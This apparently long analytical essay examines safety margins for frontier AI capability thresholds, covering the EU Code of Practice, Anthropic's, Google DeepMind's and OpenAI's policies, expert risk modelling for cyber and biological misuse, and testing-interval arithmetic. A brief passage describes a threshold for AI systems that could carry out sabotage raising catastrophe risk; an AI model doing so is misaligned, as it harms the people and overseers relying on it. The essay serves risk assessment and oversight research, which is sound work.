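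A company could use that record to set a numerical margin. Suppose it compares its estimates for ten earlier models with the best performance anyone later got from them, and finds that no estimate was too low by more than a factor of two. By the calculation used for a run of failed tasks, this result is still compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the estimate for the next model will be too low by more than that factor. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones.

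Many companies could not apply a simple factor, because the Code lets them express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company that uses such grades could create a margin by treating each risk as one grade higher than its estimate. The protection this gives depends on how wide the grades are, so two companies that both move up one grade could have very different margins.

Measure 4.2 of the Code also adds a margin in time by requiring a company to act before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks they cannot fully assess with the available data, but under the Code this means only that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. For dangers nobody has listed, the Code relies on open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and on monitoring after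 release.

Measure 7.2 requires each company to justify its safety margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, detail the margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. If those conditions arise, the company must repeat the assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

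The AI Office can therefore ask what margin a company used, but outsiders may never find out, because companies have to publish summaries of these reports only when that is needed to reduce risks. Signatories such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have disclosed information about their margins mostly in their own safety policies, which have become less quantitative over time.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

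In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. It grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

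Anthropic worried that a model might pass a threshold during training, between one test and the next, so it designed its tests to give a warning at a lower level of capability than the one it was concerned about. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the two levels, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

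The two numbers work together. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of C, the tests should give a warning at C/6. In the worst case, a model is just below C/6 at one test and grows fourfold before the next. It then reaches

4 × C/6 = ⅔ × C

which is still below the danger level by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could safely continue while the tests were running. If they gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, the company would pause training.

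Most of the buffer therefore covered growth between tests. Anthropic had separate rules for the elicitation gap. A model counted as ASL-3 if further training and better tools costing less than 1% of the original training could make it dangerous, and the company would repeat its tests every three months to catch improvements in such techniques. The buffer gave some extra protection if these measures missed something, though a factor of 1.5 may not have been enough.

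The buffer could not correct for a test that measured the wrong ability. Its size was also hard to verify, because Anthropic expressed it in effective compute but tested models on tasks. To confirm a sixfold gap, the company had to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, including on dangerous tasks that it could not ethically run.

Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be, although the company still aspired to set a precise one. Instead, the company would try to match the effort it expected from attackers and informally estimate how further progress would affect the results. It kept the fourfold testing interval but lengthened the three-month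 one to six months.

This is an honest reason for dropping a number that nobody could justify. But toxicologists could not justify the factor of 100 very well either when they adopted it, and even a rough number lets outsiders check whether a company has followed its own rule. The new standard, that models should be "sufficiently far" from a threshold, is much harder to check.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, retained one measurable gap between a test and the threshold it was meant to rule out. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. These tasks are much easier than replacing an entry-level researcher, so a model that could not do them was probably well below the real threshold. Such a gap disappears once models can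 do the tasks, and Anthropic then had to start testing for the threshold itself.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Version 3.4, from July 2026, sets no numerical buffer. The numbers it does contain, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress as one sign that AI research has been automated, define a threshold without adding a margin to it. Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and has argued that developers should present "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

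Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. Under its 2026 policy, it commits to delaying its most capable models in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures, and says it may also pause in other cases. A margin protects people only if a company acts when a result falls inside it, so this change could matter as much as the loss of the sixfold buffer.

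### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Its "early warning evaluations" use an alert threshold below those levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes such tests as a way to find out when a model is approaching a threshold. Evaluators also give the model tools and other aids, so that the system they test is closer to those people will build with it.

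The company says it may test more often, or change the alert threshold, if progress is so fast that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that the framework does not explain what the buffer is or how it determines the frequency of testing. The objection is fair, because a buffer for future progress is one of the easier margins to calculate. If a capability doubles every D months, and it takes d months to run the next test and prepare safeguards, the alert should go off no later than

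alert level = T / 2^(d/D)

where T is the critical level. Suppose T is a time horizon of 40 hours and the company needs eight months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double twice in that period, so the alert level should be 10 hours. If it doubles every three months, the alert level should be about 6 hours. A company that published T, d and D would let others check whether its buffer was keeping up with progress.

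This type of early warning allows for expected change and leaves time to respond, but it doesn't allow for errors in the test. It works only if the warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they do. The evaluators' extra tools address only part of the elicitation gap.

A margin can also lie between two thresholds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tentatively suggested in *Responsible Scaling* that companies set their ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below their ASL-4 threshold. If ASL-4 began at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. A model that had reached ASL-4 would still get ASL-3 safeguards even if the company had underestimated its risk almost a hundredfold. Unlike a margin in capability, this margin could cover almost any kind of error in the risk estimate,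 but only if the company can quantify the risk.

### Treating a threshold as reached

All these margins get harder to maintain as models improve. *Safety Cases* predicts that capability tests will be a poor basis for safety claims about much more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, for example, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities the tests look for. Before that point, a model may be too capable for its developer to show that it is safe without safeguards, even though the developer has no proof that it is dangerous.

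Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that each model needing full testing was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply the stronger safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level up. This precautionary classification shifts the burden of proof as critics who favor precaution recommend.

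Anthropic used the rule within weeks, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had the ability. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, as well as stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

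OpenAI has applied similar reasoning under its Preparedness Framework, which has two main levels. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

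In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to its system card, this was the first launch the company treated as High in that field, and it did so as a precaution.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began a limited release, with the full hacking capabilities available only to a small group of testers.

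Astra is the clearest of these cases because OpenAI was unsure at first but made a firm Critical designation after 25 days. If the designation was correct, waiting for proof would have left a Critical model under weaker controls for those 25 days. The other three cases are harder to judge. A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution may never find out whether the model would have been dangerous without them, so these cases cannot show how often precautionary classification is a false alarm.

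### How the two devices differ

Either a numerical margin or a precautionary classification can restrict a model whose measured result is below the threshold, but the reasons differ.

| | Numerical margin | Precautionary classification |
|---|---|---|
| What restricts a model | A result too close to the threshold | A failure to show that the model is below it |
| When the developer decides how much doubt to allow for | Before the test | While judging the evidence |
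| Effect of a poor test with a low score | The model may pass | The model should fail |
| What an outsider can check | The arithmetic | The reasoning, if the developer publishes it |

Suppose two developers each have a threshold of 20% and a fixed margin of 10 percentage points, and each measures a success rate of 8% for its model. The first has checked its scoring script and tried several sets of tools, while the second has done neither. Under the fixed margin, both models pass because 8% plus the margin is 18%, which is below the threshold. Under precautionary classification, the second developer should conclude that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because the low score may come from a bad test.

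Precautionary classification can cover both statistical and model uncertainty without anyone having to quantify them. It also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since better evidence is the only way to avoid the stronger safeguards. In toxicology, dividing a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) by fixed factors often discourages better testing.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak standard because it has no fixed meaning. No developer can rule out a danger completely, so each has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify the precaution. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical test also starts from the presumption that a model is dangerous, but it has a stated error rate, usually 5%. Companies that classify models as a precaution have not generally stated a comparable probability, and a company under pressure to release a model may find it easier to feel sure that it has ruled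 out the danger.

The acceptable amount of doubt also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the expected-loss rule sets the limit at a 1% probability of danger. If the developer has safeguards that burden users a tenth as much as that restriction, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A developer with working safeguards can therefore apply them even when the doubt is small, while one without them may have to delay or cancel the model.

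Precautionary classification also does not help with a danger that has no threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks and committed the company only to keep assessing them. Anthropic could not have treated a cyberattack threshold as reached, however worried its evaluators were, although it could have added safeguards in some other way. A threshold that does exist can cover some unlisted dangers. For example, an unforeseen method of attack would still count towards a broad cybersecurity threshold if evaluators had reason to suspect that the model could use it.

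The most recent Anthropic policy accounts for some of this doubt in the threshold itself. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it once it is "plausible" that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe, so a developer does not need a separate rule for doubtful cases. People can still disagree about what is plausible, just as they can about whether a danger has been ruled out.

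### Using the upper limit of the estimate

A developer can make the statistical part of its margin more precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to compare an uplift study's result with a threshold. The developer can check whether the average estimate is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. The paper does not choose between these options, but it recommends collecting a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold.

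In the trial with 153 novices, if the threshold were a twofold increase, the AI models would pass on the average estimate of 0.79 but fail on the upper end of the uncertainty range, 2.62. The upper end is the better choice for a safety decision, since models then can't pass merely because a study was small and imprecise.

The margin this creates shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If a model solves 4 of 50 independent tasks, its success rate is 8% and the upper limit is about 17%, a margin of about 9 percentage points. If it solves 40 of 500, the rate is the same but the upper limit is about 10%, a margin of about 2 points. This is appropriate for sampling error, but the larger test may have the same faulty scoring script or poor tools as the smaller one, and those errors would remain even with enough data to make the margin almost disappear.

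A developer could deal with this by multiplying the upper limit, U, by a factor for everything the statistics leave out:

k × U < T

Toxicologists do much the same when they take the lower limit of a benchmark dose and divide it by uncertainty factors. If evaluators think poor tools might have halved the score, k is 2. With a threshold of 20%, the model that solved 40 of 500 tasks then fails at just over 20%, although its upper limit alone was well below the threshold. A model that failed all 50 tasks would pass at about 12%. The formula keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate, but evaluators cannot get the value of k from the data.

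Raman and colleagues also recommend a cautious threshold, for example halfway to human experts' level, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish. On the LAB-Bench test of laboratory instructions, o1-preview scored 75%, which is below a threshold set at the experts' score of about 79% but above one set at half that score, about 40%. If guessing would yield 25%, however, the point halfway between guessing and expertise would be 52%, so a rule like this needs a stated starting point as well as a fraction.

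A more doubtful suggestion is that companies should act on "substantial" increases in risk, which Raman and colleagues define as "something greater than detectable". Larger studies can detect smaller increases. A trial with 75 people per group might miss a doubling that one with 500 would find, so a company could make a real increase look insubstantial by recruiting fewer people. Requiring the upper end of the interval to be below a fixed threshold avoids this problem.

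### Inspecting more often

When a large safety factor is impractical, engineers sometimes accept a smaller one and inspect the structure more often. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, suggest that AI developers could do the same. They note that fasteners on critical structures may have a factor of 4 or more. Engineers who use a lower factor can also add manufacturing controls or base the factor on worst-case assumptions.

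Anthropic's original buffer shows how the exchange could work. A sixfold buffer with a test after every fourfold increase left a factor of 1.5 in the worst case. Testing after every twofold increase would leave the same factor with a buffer of only three:

6/4 = 3/2 = 1.5

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might test after every doubling once models became more dangerous. Repeating tests after release can also show whether new tools have made a model more capable. This helps most when the developer can still restrict the model.

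Gipiškis and colleagues draw on general engineering practice for the idea that more frequent inspections justify smaller safety margins, and they do not test it on AI. The comparison works best for changes that an inspector can see, such as a crack growing slowly in a beam. An evaluation that rejects correct answers will do so each time it is run, so running it more often does not justify a smaller allowance for model uncertainty. Inspections can reveal an unlisted danger only if evaluators look beyond the original list of tests, and only after signs of it appear.

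Frequent testing also leaves less time to improve the tests. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the change, accepted the six-month interval for now but argued that once models are closer to being dangerous, companies should test the final version of a model before release. It added that such tests are costly and delay the release, which gives companies a reason to rush them. A developer that uses hurried tests to compensate for a small margin may reduce the risk of missing a recent change but make each result less reliable.

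## Can expert probability estimates replace a fixed margin?

Instead of choosing a factor, a developer could ask experts how uncertain they are. The experts would give each doubtful quantity a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values and how likely each one is. From these the developer would calculate a distribution for the harm an AI model might add, and act on a high percentile of it. The estimated harm has only a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile, for example. The decision rule is then

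H₉₅ < L

where H₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the estimated harm and L is the most harm the developer or regulator will accept.

This still creates a margin, but its size depends on how much doubt the experts report. Suppose the estimate has a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the experts are 95% sure that their middle estimate is right to within a factor of 2, H₉₅ is about 1.8 times the middle estimate. If they are 95% sure only to within a factor of 10, H₉₅ is about 7 times the middle estimate. Overconfident experts therefore produce too small a margin, whereas a fixed factor of 10 doesn't depend on their confidence.

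### From an attack to a distribution of harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this for AI. They start with a scenario that combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal group that uses ransomware against a small company. The expected damage in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

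They then break the attack into stages, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given that the attacker got through the one before.

They use past incidents and crime statistics to estimate the risk without AI, and an outside specialist checks the figures. They tested one reviewer by secretly altering three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one specialist could spot planted errors. A mistake that most specialists share would probably get through.

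Experts use evaluation results to estimate how much AI changes each number. Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a model that can solve it and all easier ones, but usually fails harder ones. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to get into the network. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

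For numbers without a natural ceiling, such as attackers or dollars, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of attackers could be anywhere from 10 to 90 and is most likely 20, the average is 30. The average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above 20 than below it.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines the distributions. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage, from which the developer can read any percentile.

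### The first results

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by SaferAI, the research group behind the project. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts.

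The estimates suggest that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The AI estimators said this was partly because current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

Part of the fall was probably an artefact of the AI estimators' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attacks without AI. In the example with 10 to 90 attackers, narrowing the range to between 15 and 25 lowers the average from 30 to 20, even though the best guess is still 20. The estimated risk can therefore fall because the estimator is more confident, without any evidence that attackers are doing worse.

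Both human experts and an AI model estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities for the stages of the attack differed by only 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two such quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times lower. The experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. A developer could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether it used the experts' estimates or the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

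The human experts' uncertainty grew with the capability of the hypothetical AI model, since nobody has yet seen how much help a far more capable model would give attackers. A percentile rule would widen the margin as uncertainty grew, which a fixed factor cannot do.

Other researchers have produced simpler estimates of what a given capability would mean:

- **Computer worms:** Halstead and Righetti, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the exploits needed for a fast-spreading worm. In a small pilot survey, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.
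- **Epidemics from any human cause:** *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities.
- **Epidemics from a lone attacker:** Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that the yearly chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. He put the added harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

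Both biological estimates rise by a factor of five or six, but they concern different events and different AI abilities, so the similarity only weakly supports either estimate.

### Which percentile, and of what?

In the ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates raised the human experts' average above the 75th percentile. A developer acting on the 75th percentile would therefore have been less cautious than one acting on the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model adds $10 million of expected damage a year and a 10% chance that it adds $1 billion. The average is $109 million, the 75th percentile is $10 million and the 95th is $1 billion. If the limit is $50 million, the model passes on the 75th percentile but fails on the average and the 95th percentile.

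Choosing the percentile is as much a policy decision as choosing a fixed factor. A developer also has to know what the distribution describes. Murray and colleagues model uncertainty about average yearly damage, so their 95th percentile is a high estimate of that average, not the damage in the worst year out of twenty. A once-in-a-century attack could do far more damage, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

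*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every developer. The first threshold for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens per run. A developer would have to add safeguards if the lower end of the confidence interval for its model's completion rate was above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, which gives an interval from about 3% to 56%, so OpenAI would have to add safeguards.

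Anterola and colleagues use the lower end of the interval so that the decision does not depend on a single lucky run. But with the exact interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model completes even one run (about 0.25% for one success in ten). The rule therefore requires safeguards after any success, which is cautious. It is less cautious when every run fails, because a model with a 20% chance of completing each run would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. With a threshold above zero, the upper end would be the safer choice, as it is for uplift studies.

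Anterola and colleagues also estimate harm in dollars, but they use single values and leave the simulation for later work. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage is proportional to that estimate, so the range alone gives roughly $14 billion to $136 billion, all far above their $1 billion reference point.

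An estimate this far above the limit can be off by a lot and still exceed it. However, its authors chose most of the other inputs themselves and assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the added phishing and other common crime, the estimate would still be about $18 billion, which is over the limit. For access restricted to vetted customers, the estimate is close enough to the $1 billion limit that whether the model exceeds it depends on figures nobody has measured.

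### Five uncertain stages

A simple example shows how model uncertainty can enter a calculation that seems to include every doubt. An attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.5⁵ = 3.1%

The experts are 95% sure that each estimate is right to within a factor of 2, so the chance for each stage could be as low as 25% or as high as 100%. The range for the whole attack depends on whether the errors in these estimates are related.

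| Errors in the five estimates | Total error, either way | Range for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2^√5, or about 4.7 times | 0.7% to 15% |
| Fully dependent | 2⁵, or 32 times | 0.1% to 100% |

If the errors are independent and log-normal, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. If the errors are fully dependent, all five estimates are wrong in the same direction. With a limit of 20%, the attack is acceptable under the first assumption and unacceptable under the second. The assumption about dependence matters more than a fairly large correction to every estimate. Raising every best guess from 50% to 60% would multiply the result by 2.5, while switching from independent to dependent errors multiplies the upper end by almost 7.

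Dependence between stages can change the average as well as the range. Suppose each of the five stages is equally likely to have a 25% or a 75% chance of success. If the stages vary independently, the average chance for the whole attack is still 3.1%. If all five chances are low together or high together, the average is about 12%, midway between 0.1% and 23.7%.

Experts' estimates in an AI evaluation are likely to share errors. If testers gave the model poor tools, experts who rely on the test results will probably underestimate what it can do at every stage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if they included the chance of poor elicitation in their calculation, it "would dominate any other parameter".

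Their method handles some kinds of dependence. Experts estimate each stage assuming the attacker got through the previous one, so they can take into account that someone who has already broken in is probably skilled. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also preserves the difference between optimists and pessimists. Neither step helps if all the experts make the same mistake. The method also leaves out the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it is more likely to succeed.

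### Many narrow questions or one broad one

In the discussion below SaferAI's article, a commenter argued that experts would give better answers if asked directly how much damage to expect. They could consider effects that the formula omits, such as a profitable attack attracting many more attackers, or heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences. The commenter added that if experts agree on every stage but disagree about the total, the organisers' choice of formula is hiding the real disagreement.

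SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a broad question might lead each of them to imagine a different attack. It cited older research suggesting that breaking a question down improves estimates, but had not tested this for AI. The answers to narrow questions also show which stage is responsible for the risk, which a single overall estimate cannot do.

The commenter's last point is persuasive, because agreement on the parts is reassuring only if the experts also accept how the formula combines them. Asking both kinds of question would reveal a disagreement. If the experts' direct estimates were, for example, ten times the calculated ones, the developer would know that something was missing, though not which figure was right. SaferAI said it would like to use broad estimates as a check, but had lacked the time and money.

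The article's main argument for using numbers before they are reliable comes from nuclear power. In 1975, US regulators published the first systematic calculation of reactor accident risks. Critics attacked its estimates, and the regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the large failures regulators had focused on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began with such events. This supports using the calculations to find weak points, but it is not evidence that an early estimate is accurate enough to replace a margin.

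### How well do experts forecast AI?

Experts' percentiles are reliable only if the experts are well calibrated, so that about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. Murray and colleagues could not check this for their nine specialists because nobody knows the true values. They instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as one would expect if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38, with 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, but even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group was right.

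Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving problems in virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected.

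Matching the virologists was also one of the conditions under which the median specialist raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Someone who expected AI to meet this condition only after 2030 would have kept using a figure near 0.3% until then. The higher estimate depended on other abilities too, so o3's result alone did not justify it. But a forecast of harm can be too low because experts expect a capability to arrive later than it does.

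One missed forecast does not establish how well experts are calibrated. That forecast was also about the speed of AI progress rather than the damage that follows, and forecasts of damage take much longer to check. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help to show which estimate was right.

The same difficulty applies to broader forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record on other questions, gave 70%. Both groups take the danger seriously, but a developer cannot wait until 2050 to find out whether their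 forecasts were reliable.

Some predictions could be tested sooner. Murray and colleagues suggest recording forecasts before uplift studies begin and comparing them with the results. They also expect that security companies would notice if ransomware attacks rose by one of the larger amounts they predict. SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents.

### Can a probability express any doubt?

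On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so people can assign one to anything they are unsure of, including whether their own analysis is wrong. An analyst who doesn't know whether the errors in the five-stage example are independent could give a 50% chance to each possibility and combine the results. The formula for a flawed safety argument does much the same.

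The risk researchers Roger Flage, Terje Aven and colleagues object that a precise probability can hide how weak the knowledge behind it is. Two teams might both report a 1% chance that an attack succeeds, one based on 10,000 trials and the other on a guess. A developer who sees only the two figures cannot tell which one to rely on.

A Bayesian can answer that the two estimates respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the first team has seen 100 successes in 10,000 trials, and the second gives its guess the weight of one success in 100 trials. If each then sees one success in ten new trials, the first estimate stays at about 1.0%, while the second rises to about 1.8%. Reporting full distributions instead of single figures would have shown this difference before the new trials.

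This is a good answer when the weight given to the guess has some basis. But someone had to decide that the guess was worth 100 trials, perhaps on the basis of weak knowledge. One alternative is to report a range of probabilities without saying which value is most likely. In the five-stage example, an analyst who could not choose between the two assumptions would report that the upper limit lies somewhere between 15% and 100%. This range represents the analyst's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure would. But it includes values on both sides of a 20% limit, so the developer would need another rule to reach a decision, such as acting on the worst value in the range.

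The two views also differ on dangers nobody has listed. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "everything else". In the type of network Murray and colleagues use, a "leak" term does this by covering routes to success that the model omits. Giving these routes a 3% chance in the five-stage example would nearly double the total, from 3.1% to 6.0%. Murray and colleagues set the term to zero for simplicity. An analyst could base the leak term on how often past attackers used an unexpected route, but AI might change that frequency.

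Someone who shares the concern of Flage, Aven and colleagues would instead state that the list may be incomplete and refuse to put a number on what is missing. This avoids false precision but gives the developer no basis for deciding how much protection to add. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely novel threats need a different approach from theirs. If experts become better calibrated, their distributions can therefore replace the part of a fixed margin that covers doubts they can describe. A developer would still need a separate allowance for the rest, and would have to use judgement to set its size.

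### Too much caution

If an analyst who distrusts the estimates raises each one a little to be safe, the results may be too conservative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cautions that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf". If developers repeatedly warn of disasters that do not happen, people may ignore a later warning that is correct.

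Small exaggerations in the individual estimates multiply when they are combined. Raising the estimated probability of success at each of the five stages from 50% to 75% increases the chance of a successful attack from 3.1% to about 24%. If the analyst also doubles the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the estimated harm is about 30 times the original figure, although no single change looks extreme. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from caution rather than evidence.

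An analyst can give an honest distribution for each quantity and add caution only once, through the choice of percentile. The developer can then publish the middle estimate beside the 95th percentile, so readers can see the size of the margin. If the expected harm does not appear, readers can compare events with the middle estimate instead of treating a deliberately cautious figure as a failed prediction.

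## When can a safety margin be relied on?

A safety margin protects people if the model's true ability stays below the capability threshold until the developer's next test. The margin therefore has to cover every error that made the measurement too low, plus any ability the model or its successor gains before that test.

### A budget of three doublings

Suppose a developer measures a model's time horizon at 2 hours and has set its threshold at 16 hours. The safety margin is three doublings, which the developer can divide among the sources of uncertainty it needs to allow for.

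Sampling error uses one doubling, since METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. The elicitation gap uses another if the developer thinks attackers with better tools could double what its testers achieved. That leaves one doubling for growth, which may come from further training, a new model, or tools that people invent after release. In general,

time left = D × (log₂(T/m) − s − e)

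where T is the threshold, m the measured horizon, D the time in which horizons double, and s and e the doublings set aside for sampling error and the elicitation gap.

The last doubling takes about 3 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR published in January 2026. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time in METR's results at 4.2 months, and at that rate the last doubling takes about 4 months. On METR's older trend, from 2019 to 2025, it takes about 7 months.

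The developer has to run the next test and prepare any safeguards within that time. If it tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, the budget runs out too early under both recent estimates. At 89 days per doubling, six months of growth includes two doublings instead of one, so the model would pass only if its measured time horizon were 1 hour or less.

The allowance for elicitation may also be too small. AISI increased the time horizon sevenfold by allowing more tokens, which is 2.8 doublings and nearly the whole budget.

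The growth rate is not constant either. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for almost three months and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling that used to take 4 months would take about 2 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1 months. METR cautioned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

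### Which errors cancel out

The budget counts the elicitation gap in full on top of the sampling error. For two independent random errors, adding them like this would be too cautious. Suppose the choice of tasks could put the result wrong by one doubling either way, and so could random scatter in the times of the human experts. Both errors would have to be large and in the same direction to produce an error of two doublings. About half the time they point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined allowance is the root of the sum of squares:

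√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 doublings

An elicitation gap only ever makes the result too low, so it can't cancel out, and the developer has to add it in full. If the developer wrongly put it under the square root with the sampling error, it would think it had 1.6 doublings left instead of 1. At 89 days per doubling, it would then seem safe to postpone the next test by more than seven weeks. Growth between tests also goes in one direction, so the developer has to add that in full as well.

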